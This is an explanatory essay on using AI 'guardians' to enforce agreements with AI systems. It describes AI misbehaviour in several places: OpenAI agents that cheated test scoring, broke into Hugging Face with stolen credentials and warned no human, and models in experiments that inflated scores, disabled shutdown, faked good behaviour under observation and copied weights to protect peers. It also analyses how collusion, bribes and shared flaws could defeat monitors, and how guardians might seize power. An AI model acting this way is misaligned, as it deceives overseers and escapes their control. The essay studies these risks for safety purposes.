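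The proposal doesn't say who would settle disputes between guardians. For example, the American guardian might want to prevent a Chinese attack on Taiwan, while the Chinese guardian wanted to protect the attack from interference. A calculation shows how much the rule for disagreements matters. Suppose both guardians examine an American AI and judge it independently. If the AI has broken its agreement to America's benefit, the Chinese guardian reports the breach 90 percent of the time and the American one 40 percent. If the AI is innocent, the Chinese guardian falsely accuses it 20 percent of the time and the American one 1 percent. Suppose also that a neutral panel would decide 80 percent of disputed cases correctly.

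| Rule | Breaches punished | Innocent AIs punished |
|---|---|---|
| Both guardians must agree | 36% | 0.2% |
| Either guardian can act alone | 94% | 21% |
| A neutral panel decides when they disagree | 82% | 4% |

Requiring both guardians to agree gives each country a veto, and 36 percent is too low to protect even the good bargain. Letting either guardian act alone would deter breaches, but guardians would punish one innocent AI in five, and an American official might reasonably see that as harassment. The panel does much better than either rule, but its members would have to be independent of both governments and might have to judge evidence that only AI systems could understand.

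A commenter on the watchman proposal prefers dividing the world into separate jurisdictions, and welcomes the possibility that some watchmen would be more permissive than others. Separate jurisdictions would avoid some disputes, but differences in permissiveness would weaken an agreement with an AI, because the AI could move its work to the most permissive jurisdiction. Each guardian would have to enforce the same limits, and somebody would have to check that it did.

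A different commenter imagines a "Guardian Council" of AIs and human overseers, created by a coalition of major powers. Its founders would be tempted to evade it and race for dominance, so the council would have to monitor them as closely as it monitors everyone else. The commenter compares this to an armed standoff that could not last but might give people time to build something better.

### Rules built into the chips

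Rival blocs could rely less on each other's guardians if the chips themselves blocked forbidden uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It resembles the sealed second processor that Scher and Thiergart suggest, and could also enforce limits on what the chip does. Both proposals concern agreements between states, but the same chips could enforce a signatory AI's quota in every country that used them.

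Each bloc would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in any processor it designed. Some people have long suspected America's National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards in this way. Existing commercial designs might also be too insecure, since companies rush to release new chips. The blocs could instead design the processor together and require engineers to justify every choice, so that suspicious choices would stand out.

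Blocs that trusted each other even less could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. The blocs could also place one's tamper-resistant enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest the extra parts might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed the two would not collude.

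Double processors would help with the coalition problem. If Bloc B secretly agreed to let the AI exceed its quota, Bloc B could tamper with its own processor, but Bloc A's processor would still block the work. The AI and Bloc B would have to defeat both processors or find chips that had neither.

A simpler method is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives each a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not use this method for the guarantee processors, because a bloc could build in a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips unexpectedly.

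Inspectors from both blocs would also have to watch production. They could send chips to randomly chosen testing sites and customers, so that nobody could arrange to receive a compromised batch. They might also exhaustively test one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur compromised 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one of them about 63 percent of the time. If a saboteur compromised only 100, the chance would be under 10 percent. Testing would therefore work better against a hidden training project, which needs many compromised chips, than against the theft of a model's weights, which might require only one.

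Chips made before the agreement would remain a problem until the blocs registered or replaced them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Hardware rules would therefore be most useful if the blocs began preparing the agreement before they needed it.

### How could the strongest state reassure the others?

In the coalition example, Bloc B protects the AI partly because it fears Bloc A. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reduce a similar fear among its rivals. Under their strategy, which they call restraint, the United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against everyone else. Rivals who believed AI could bring such an advantage might start a war to prevent it, though Patell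 and Guest are unsure whether AI could. They do not discuss agreements with AIs.

Promises of restraint are hard to believe for two reasons. First, power can shift, and a loss that would deter the United States from breaking a promise today might seem trivial after AI had made it far richer. Second, a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes those already in it.

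In their model, some expensive gestures would achieve little. Suppose dominating a rival is worth 100 to an aggressive government and peace is worth 0. If the penalty for breaking a public promise is 30, domination is still worth 70, so the government breaks the promise. Only a penalty of at least 100 would stop it. Spending 30 beforehand to prove good intentions does not help, because that money is gone whatever the government does later. An aggressive government would willingly spend it to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

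Collateral that a government keeps only by honoring its promise is more useful. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In the coalition example, Bloc A might keep 10 of its 40 points of capability in a neutral country. If Bloc A turned on Bloc B after the two had defeated the AI, the host could destroy those chips, leaving each bloc with 30 points. Keeping the chips in Bloc B would be riskier for Bloc A, because Bloc B could seize them and join the AI, giving Bloc B and the AI 70 points against Bloc A's 30.

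A powerful government might also recover its chips by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. Like an AI's deposit, the number of chips abroad would have to grow as the country became richer.

A stricter approach would be to make domination impossible. Developers could train American AIs to refuse to help anyone attack another country's sovereignty, but they cannot yet make refusals reliable. Rivals would also want proof that there were no secret AIs without this training, and that the trained AIs would not help build successors without it. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

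Weapons could also have built-in limits on their use. A missile could disable itself when it enters a certain country's airspace, which only requires tracking its location. A missile could also be built to fire only after an enemy attack, but it would have to detect the attack, and both sides would have reason to fool its sensors. The United States could also install a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Nobody could then decide to excuse the attack, but a false or faked alarm could cripple the country's defences.

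Less drastic measures include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AIs should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are close. They accept that the United States is very unlikely to adopt the more drastic measures today, and that even these may not reassure a rival that is certain America will gain the advantage and use it.

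Real rivals are rarely certain how much danger they face. Suppose a government sees a 50 percent chance that domination is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will achieve it first and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then attack. The combined danger is 10 percent. Halving the chance of attack would reduce it to 5 percent, which might be enough to prevent a war. The United States would also need to show restraint only until the rival had caught up or found another defence. Guardians would need similar reassurance from the leading state, which has to convince weaker states that helping to punish an AI will not leave them at the leading state's mercy.

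### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements matched closely, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither mentioned guardians or agreements with AIs.

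The planned US-China incident channel could help governments avoid blaming each other for an AI's actions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, American officials could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it would say the same thing, so the denial would be much more convincing if officials sent the agents' logs with it.

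Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

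Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

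The next day, Trump, who had previously argued that regulation would help China, said that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

By late November, the dialogue had produced another leaders' meeting and a promise of rules, but no rules had been published. The incident channel comes closest to the evidence-sharing commitment that Blocs A and B would need, but it does not yet oblige either country to share evidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told The Straits Times before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20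 summit in Miami in December.

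## Would guardians act against other AIs or side with them?

A guardian that favours no country or company might still let a breach pass because the offender is another AI. Running several guardians helps only if they don't all let the same breach pass. But they might share a flaw, agree with the offending AI to keep quiet, accept a share of its gains, or dislike seeing another AI shut down.

### Could one flaw disable every guardian?

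In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced AIs would probably be very similar to each other. Training a model costs far more than running another copy of it, so a developer with one good model has little reason to train a different one for each job. Competitors also tend to imitate methods that work. Hubinger concluded that these AIs would probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. He was not discussing guardians, but if a company built a guardian and a signatory AI from the same model, a hidden goal in one would probably be in the other too.

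A small chance that all the guardians share a flaw can cancel most of the benefit of adding more of them. Suppose each guardian has a 10 percent chance of missing a particular breach. The last column adds a 5 percent chance that they all have a flaw that makes them miss it.

| Guardians | Chance that all miss the breach, if they fail independently | Chance that all miss it, with a possible shared flaw |
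|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost none | 5.0% |

Adding more copies of a guardian after the second hardly helps. If the copies share a flaw that the signatory AI knows about, the AI can choose a breach that the flaw conceals. A signatory with the same training as the guardians might even find the flaw by testing itself. But similarity can help guardians too, because a guardian may more easily recognise a plan that it could have thought of itself.

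### Paying AIs to report one another

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how a developer could justify the claim that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to consider what each system could do alone and what several could do together. The paper discusses an AI police force, in which some AIs, the workers, do ordinary work and others, the watchdogs, look for misconduct. A watchdog earns a reward when it reports a worker and proves the accusation. This works only if people can verify accusations and watchdogs do not collude with workers. The same scheme could apply to guardians watching a signatory AI.

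The two conditions affect each other, because collusion takes smaller bribes when accusations are hard to verify. Suppose six watchdogs would notice a breach, and each gets 10 for a report that people accept. If people can verify 90 percent of true reports, reporting is worth 9 on average, so the signatory AI would have to pay the six watchdogs a total of 54 to stay quiet. Under the good bargain from the earlier example, an unpunished breach is worth only 40 more than keeping the agreement, so the bribes would exceed the AI's gain. If people can verify only half of true reports, the bribes fall to 30, which is less than the gain. Under the poor bargain, a breach is worth 90 more, which exceeds the bribes in both cases.

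Watchdogs might also invent breaches. If an accepted report earns 10 and people would believe 30 percent of false reports, each false report is worth an average of 3 to the watchdog. A fine of 5 for every rejected report makes lying unprofitable, since 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. But if people can verify only half of true reports, the fine also lowers the average value of a true report from 5 to 2.5. The signatory AI could then buy the silence of all six watchdogs for a total of 15.

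People can verify some accusations easily. If a watchdog reports an undeclared data centre, inspectors can visit the address. It is much harder to judge an accusation that an AI's economic advice will leave people helpless in five years, because the accuser and the accused might agree about everything people can check in the next three months. People could ask both AIs for detailed predictions, find the earliest date on which these differ, and wait to see which AI was right. Over time, each would build a track record. But an AI could be honest about small matters for years to win trust for one important lie.

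Even guardians that disliked people might report each other for colluding if the first to report earned a reward and the rest lost theirs for staying silent. Bribes also face the commitment problem, because a signatory AI that promises guardians a reward no longer needs them once it has escaped. Guardians that foresee this would ask for the bribe in advance, which could leave evidence.

AIs may be better than people at overcoming these difficulties. They might inspect each other's code, or merge as two AIs do in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Copies of the same model might not need to communicate. If people separately asked two copies whether a third had broken its agreement, both might reason the same way and decide to protect the third copy, leaving no message to intercept.

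### Would rivalry protect people?

The science fiction writer David Brin makes a broader case for setting AIs against one another. In a 2023 Wired essay, he argued that societies have restrained powerful people by making them compete, as companies do in markets and lawyers do in court. Someone who faces a very clever lawyer can hire another. Brin would similarly reward AIs for exposing each other's misconduct, and would give each AI a registered identity tied to particular hardware so that others would know which AI they were dealing with.

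Using several rival guardians relies less on any one AI's good character than using a single guardian does. But the rivals need a reason to keep competing, and people need to remain the judges. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case may both prefer rules so complicated that everyone needs a lawyer. Rival AIs could likewise expose each other's breaches of their agreements with humanity while agreeing to move more decisions to courts that only AIs understand. People would then have little influence over the result, even though the AIs were still visibly competing.

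Another argument is that AIs would defend property rights out of self-interest, much as Arbel and colleagues expect of companies run by AIs. An AI that helped take people's property would set a precedent that a stronger AI might later use against it. Most people over 80 no longer work, but society doesn't seize their savings, partly because younger people expect to grow old. An AI would also expect newer models to make it obsolete, so it might want the law to protect owners who can no longer earn much.

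Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and could gain another 5 by joining in a seizure of human property. If the precedent raised the AI's chance of later losing everything by more than about 5 percentage points, the AI would do better to defend people's rights. If it could gain 50 instead, the added risk would have to exceed 33 percentage points. The argument therefore works best when people own little compared with the AIs.

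It also assumes that AIs could not adopt a rule that protects only AIs. Despite divisions among their governments, settlers in North America often respected one another's land titles while taking land from Indigenous peoples. AIs could similarly respect only one another's property, and an AI protected by that rule would have little to fear from a seizure of human property. People would be safer if AIs and humans owned many things jointly, or if the same records and courts protected both, because AIs could not then deny people protection without endangering their own claims.

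### What happened when OpenAI's agents could have warned someone?

In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, many AI agents in a large group knew that others were breaking the rules. Nobody had appointed the agents as guardians, and no agreement with an AI was involved.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent had to break into a program by using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible, and many of the agents given impossible ones started looking for ways to cheat. Some found a way to leave messages for one another.

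Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the 700 aimed to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work so that they could cheat it.

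About 500 agents on the board did not take part, some because they had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined entirely because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another refused on ethical grounds to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

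No agent warned a human. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. The agents were not independent, because about 95 percent of those in the attack were copies of a single research model. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI. If the 1,200 agents had been independent and each had a 1 in 400 chance of warning somebody, the chance of at least one warning would have been 95 percent.

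The agents did police one another, but mostly by their own rules. They could tell others to hold off or veto a plan. One agent found a way to send email from a hacked system and asked the board whether it could write to a researcher to request private data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. When confusion over names led agents to act on the wrong messages, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Brin hopes for this kind of mutual accountability, but these agents were accountable to the group, not to people. Brin could fairly reply that nobody had given them a reason to compete, since one agent's success did not set another back.

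Some agents also took risks for the group without any enforceable promise of getting something in return. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help others cheat. When one agent tried to delay such an experiment, another urged it to honour its commitment, and the first agent seems to have decided to go ahead. If guardians and signatory AIs trusted each other this readily, the difficulty of enforcing a bribe would do little to protect people.

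Loyalty to other AIs was probably not the agents' main motive. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though nobody checked the classifications in detail. Agents could give several reasons, and 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. A shared interest may therefore have been enough to bring the agents together. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could also explain their behaviour.

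Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the attack began. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

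CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A guardian enforcing an agreement would need to respond much faster than OpenAI did.

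OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with reduced safeguards. The technical report claims that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, a separate monitor might have raised the alarm when 1,200 peers did not. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but thought the company's filters for hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

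The investigation itself also shows how hard it is to use AIs to judge other AIs. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

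Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also think people could not have completed a similar investigation in the time available without AI. People would face much the same problem with guardians, because the speed that makes guardians useful also makes their work hard to check.

### Do models protect other models in experiments?

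*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether one AI would protect another from being shut down. The eight models tested came from six developers and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In each test, a model called the critic had to evaluate another AI agent or manage a server that held the agent's weights. If the critic followed its instructions, the other agent would be shut down or lose its weights. The critic learned how well the two had worked together, but nobody asked it to protect the other agent.

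In one test, the researchers asked the critic to score 20 of the agent's answers, chosen so that the agent would fail. In another, they asked the critic to move only recent files from a server that was about to close, and the agent's weights were too old to qualify. They counted four kinds of misconduct: inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving well only when people seemed to be watching, and copying the agent's weights to another server.

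All eight models protected the other agent in some of the tests. They did so more often when they had cooperated well with it, and the rate reached 99 percent in the most extreme case. They sometimes protected even an agent they recognised as uncooperative. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts had not mentioned protecting the agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

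An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated some of the tests on five of the models and found the same pattern in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran their own tests of Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, possibly because Google had changed the model or the software around it. People might therefore have to retest a guardian after every update, even one that wasn't meant to change how it treats other AIs.

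To compare AIs with people, the replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they protected the AI, which is evidence against these models having a special loyalty to other AIs. A guardian that is reluctant to punish anyone could still let a breach pass, but it would be less likely to join an attack on people than a guardian loyal to other AIs would be.

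Some models, especially the two Claude models, refused the task on the grounds that shutting down the other agent was unethical. An open refusal is much safer than a false score, since people would know they had to find another guardian. The replication, which tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training, suggests that training can move behaviour in the wrong direction. The sum of the model's rates for the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed (16.3 percent, then 17.5, then 15.1). But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 percent to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 percent to 5.0. This is a single small model, so larger ones may respond differently.

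The high rates in these experiments are limited evidence of how models would respond to a breach. The other agent had done poor work or was taking up space on a server, but it had not attacked anybody or broken a promise. A model that would save an incompetent agent might still report a dangerous one. The scenarios were also artificial, nobody had trained the models as guardians, and another AI, GPT-4.1-mini, did some of the scoring. A better test would give a model clear evidence that another AI was breaking an agreement and an easy way to tell a person, then measure how often it reported the breach.

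### What could make guardians more reliable?

People could commission guardians from several developers and require different training methods and data. This is the most direct answer to Hubinger's concern, but using different developers may not be enough. All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected other agents, although they came from six companies in two countries. Developers learn from much of the same writing and copy one another's methods. Before treating two guardians as independent, people should test whether they make the same mistakes on the same staged breaches.

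Guardians also need an easy way to reach people. Several of OpenAI's agents considered reporting what they saw but did not know how. People could give every guardian a private channel to an office outside the company that runs it, so that neither the signatory AI nor the other guardians could read or block a report. The agents also stayed silent because they believed reporting was somebody else's job. A channel would not have changed that belief, so developers would also have to make reporting an explicit duty. The office would need enough staff to deal with mistaken reports without delaying real ones.

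Since models protected agents they had worked well with, people could keep guardians from forming such relationships by rotating them between signatory AIs, as some countries require companies to change auditors. People could also remove names and past dealings from the records a guardian examines. These measures would weaken favouritism based on shared history, but a guardian might still recognise another AI by its style, and it might be reluctant to punish even an AI it had never worked with.

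Inspectors could test a guardian's honesty by offering it staged bribes. If one offer in ten were staged, and the penalty for accepting a staged offer were more than nine times the value of the bribe, the guardian would lose on average by accepting offers. This fails if the guardian can tell staged offers from real ones, and models do sometimes recognise tests. The signatory AI could also offer things that inspectors can't, such as a share of the power it hopes to gain.

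Rewards can encourage guardians to report breaches, but only if guardians want what people offer. Kolt raises the same doubt about fines. A reward that rises with the size of the breach might also tempt a guardian to let a small breach grow before reporting it. Larger rewards for early reports would reduce this temptation. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested publicly honouring the agent that declined to join the attack. This would cost almost nothing, but nobody knows whether future models would learn from the example.

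Each of these measures would be more effective if some evidence came from sources other than guardians. Power meters, for example, can't be swayed by sympathy for a signatory AI or by an offer to share its gains.

### Guardians that seize power

A guardian might use its position to rule instead of siding with people or other AIs. Rome's Praetorian Guard, whose job was to protect the emperor, killed Pertinax in 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder. A guardian strong enough to defeat every other AI would have a similar opportunity, and it might not need to rebel openly. It could exaggerate threats until officials gave it more computing power, then refuse to step down, claiming the danger had not passed. Clymer and colleagues list "coup-proofing" among the ways of giving AIs an incentive to behave. Governments that fear a coup often divide their forces among rival commanders. People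 could similarly have different guardians detect breaches, judge the evidence and carry out punishments, while humans control the power switches. This would slow the response to a real breach, and it would fail if the guardians decided to rule together.
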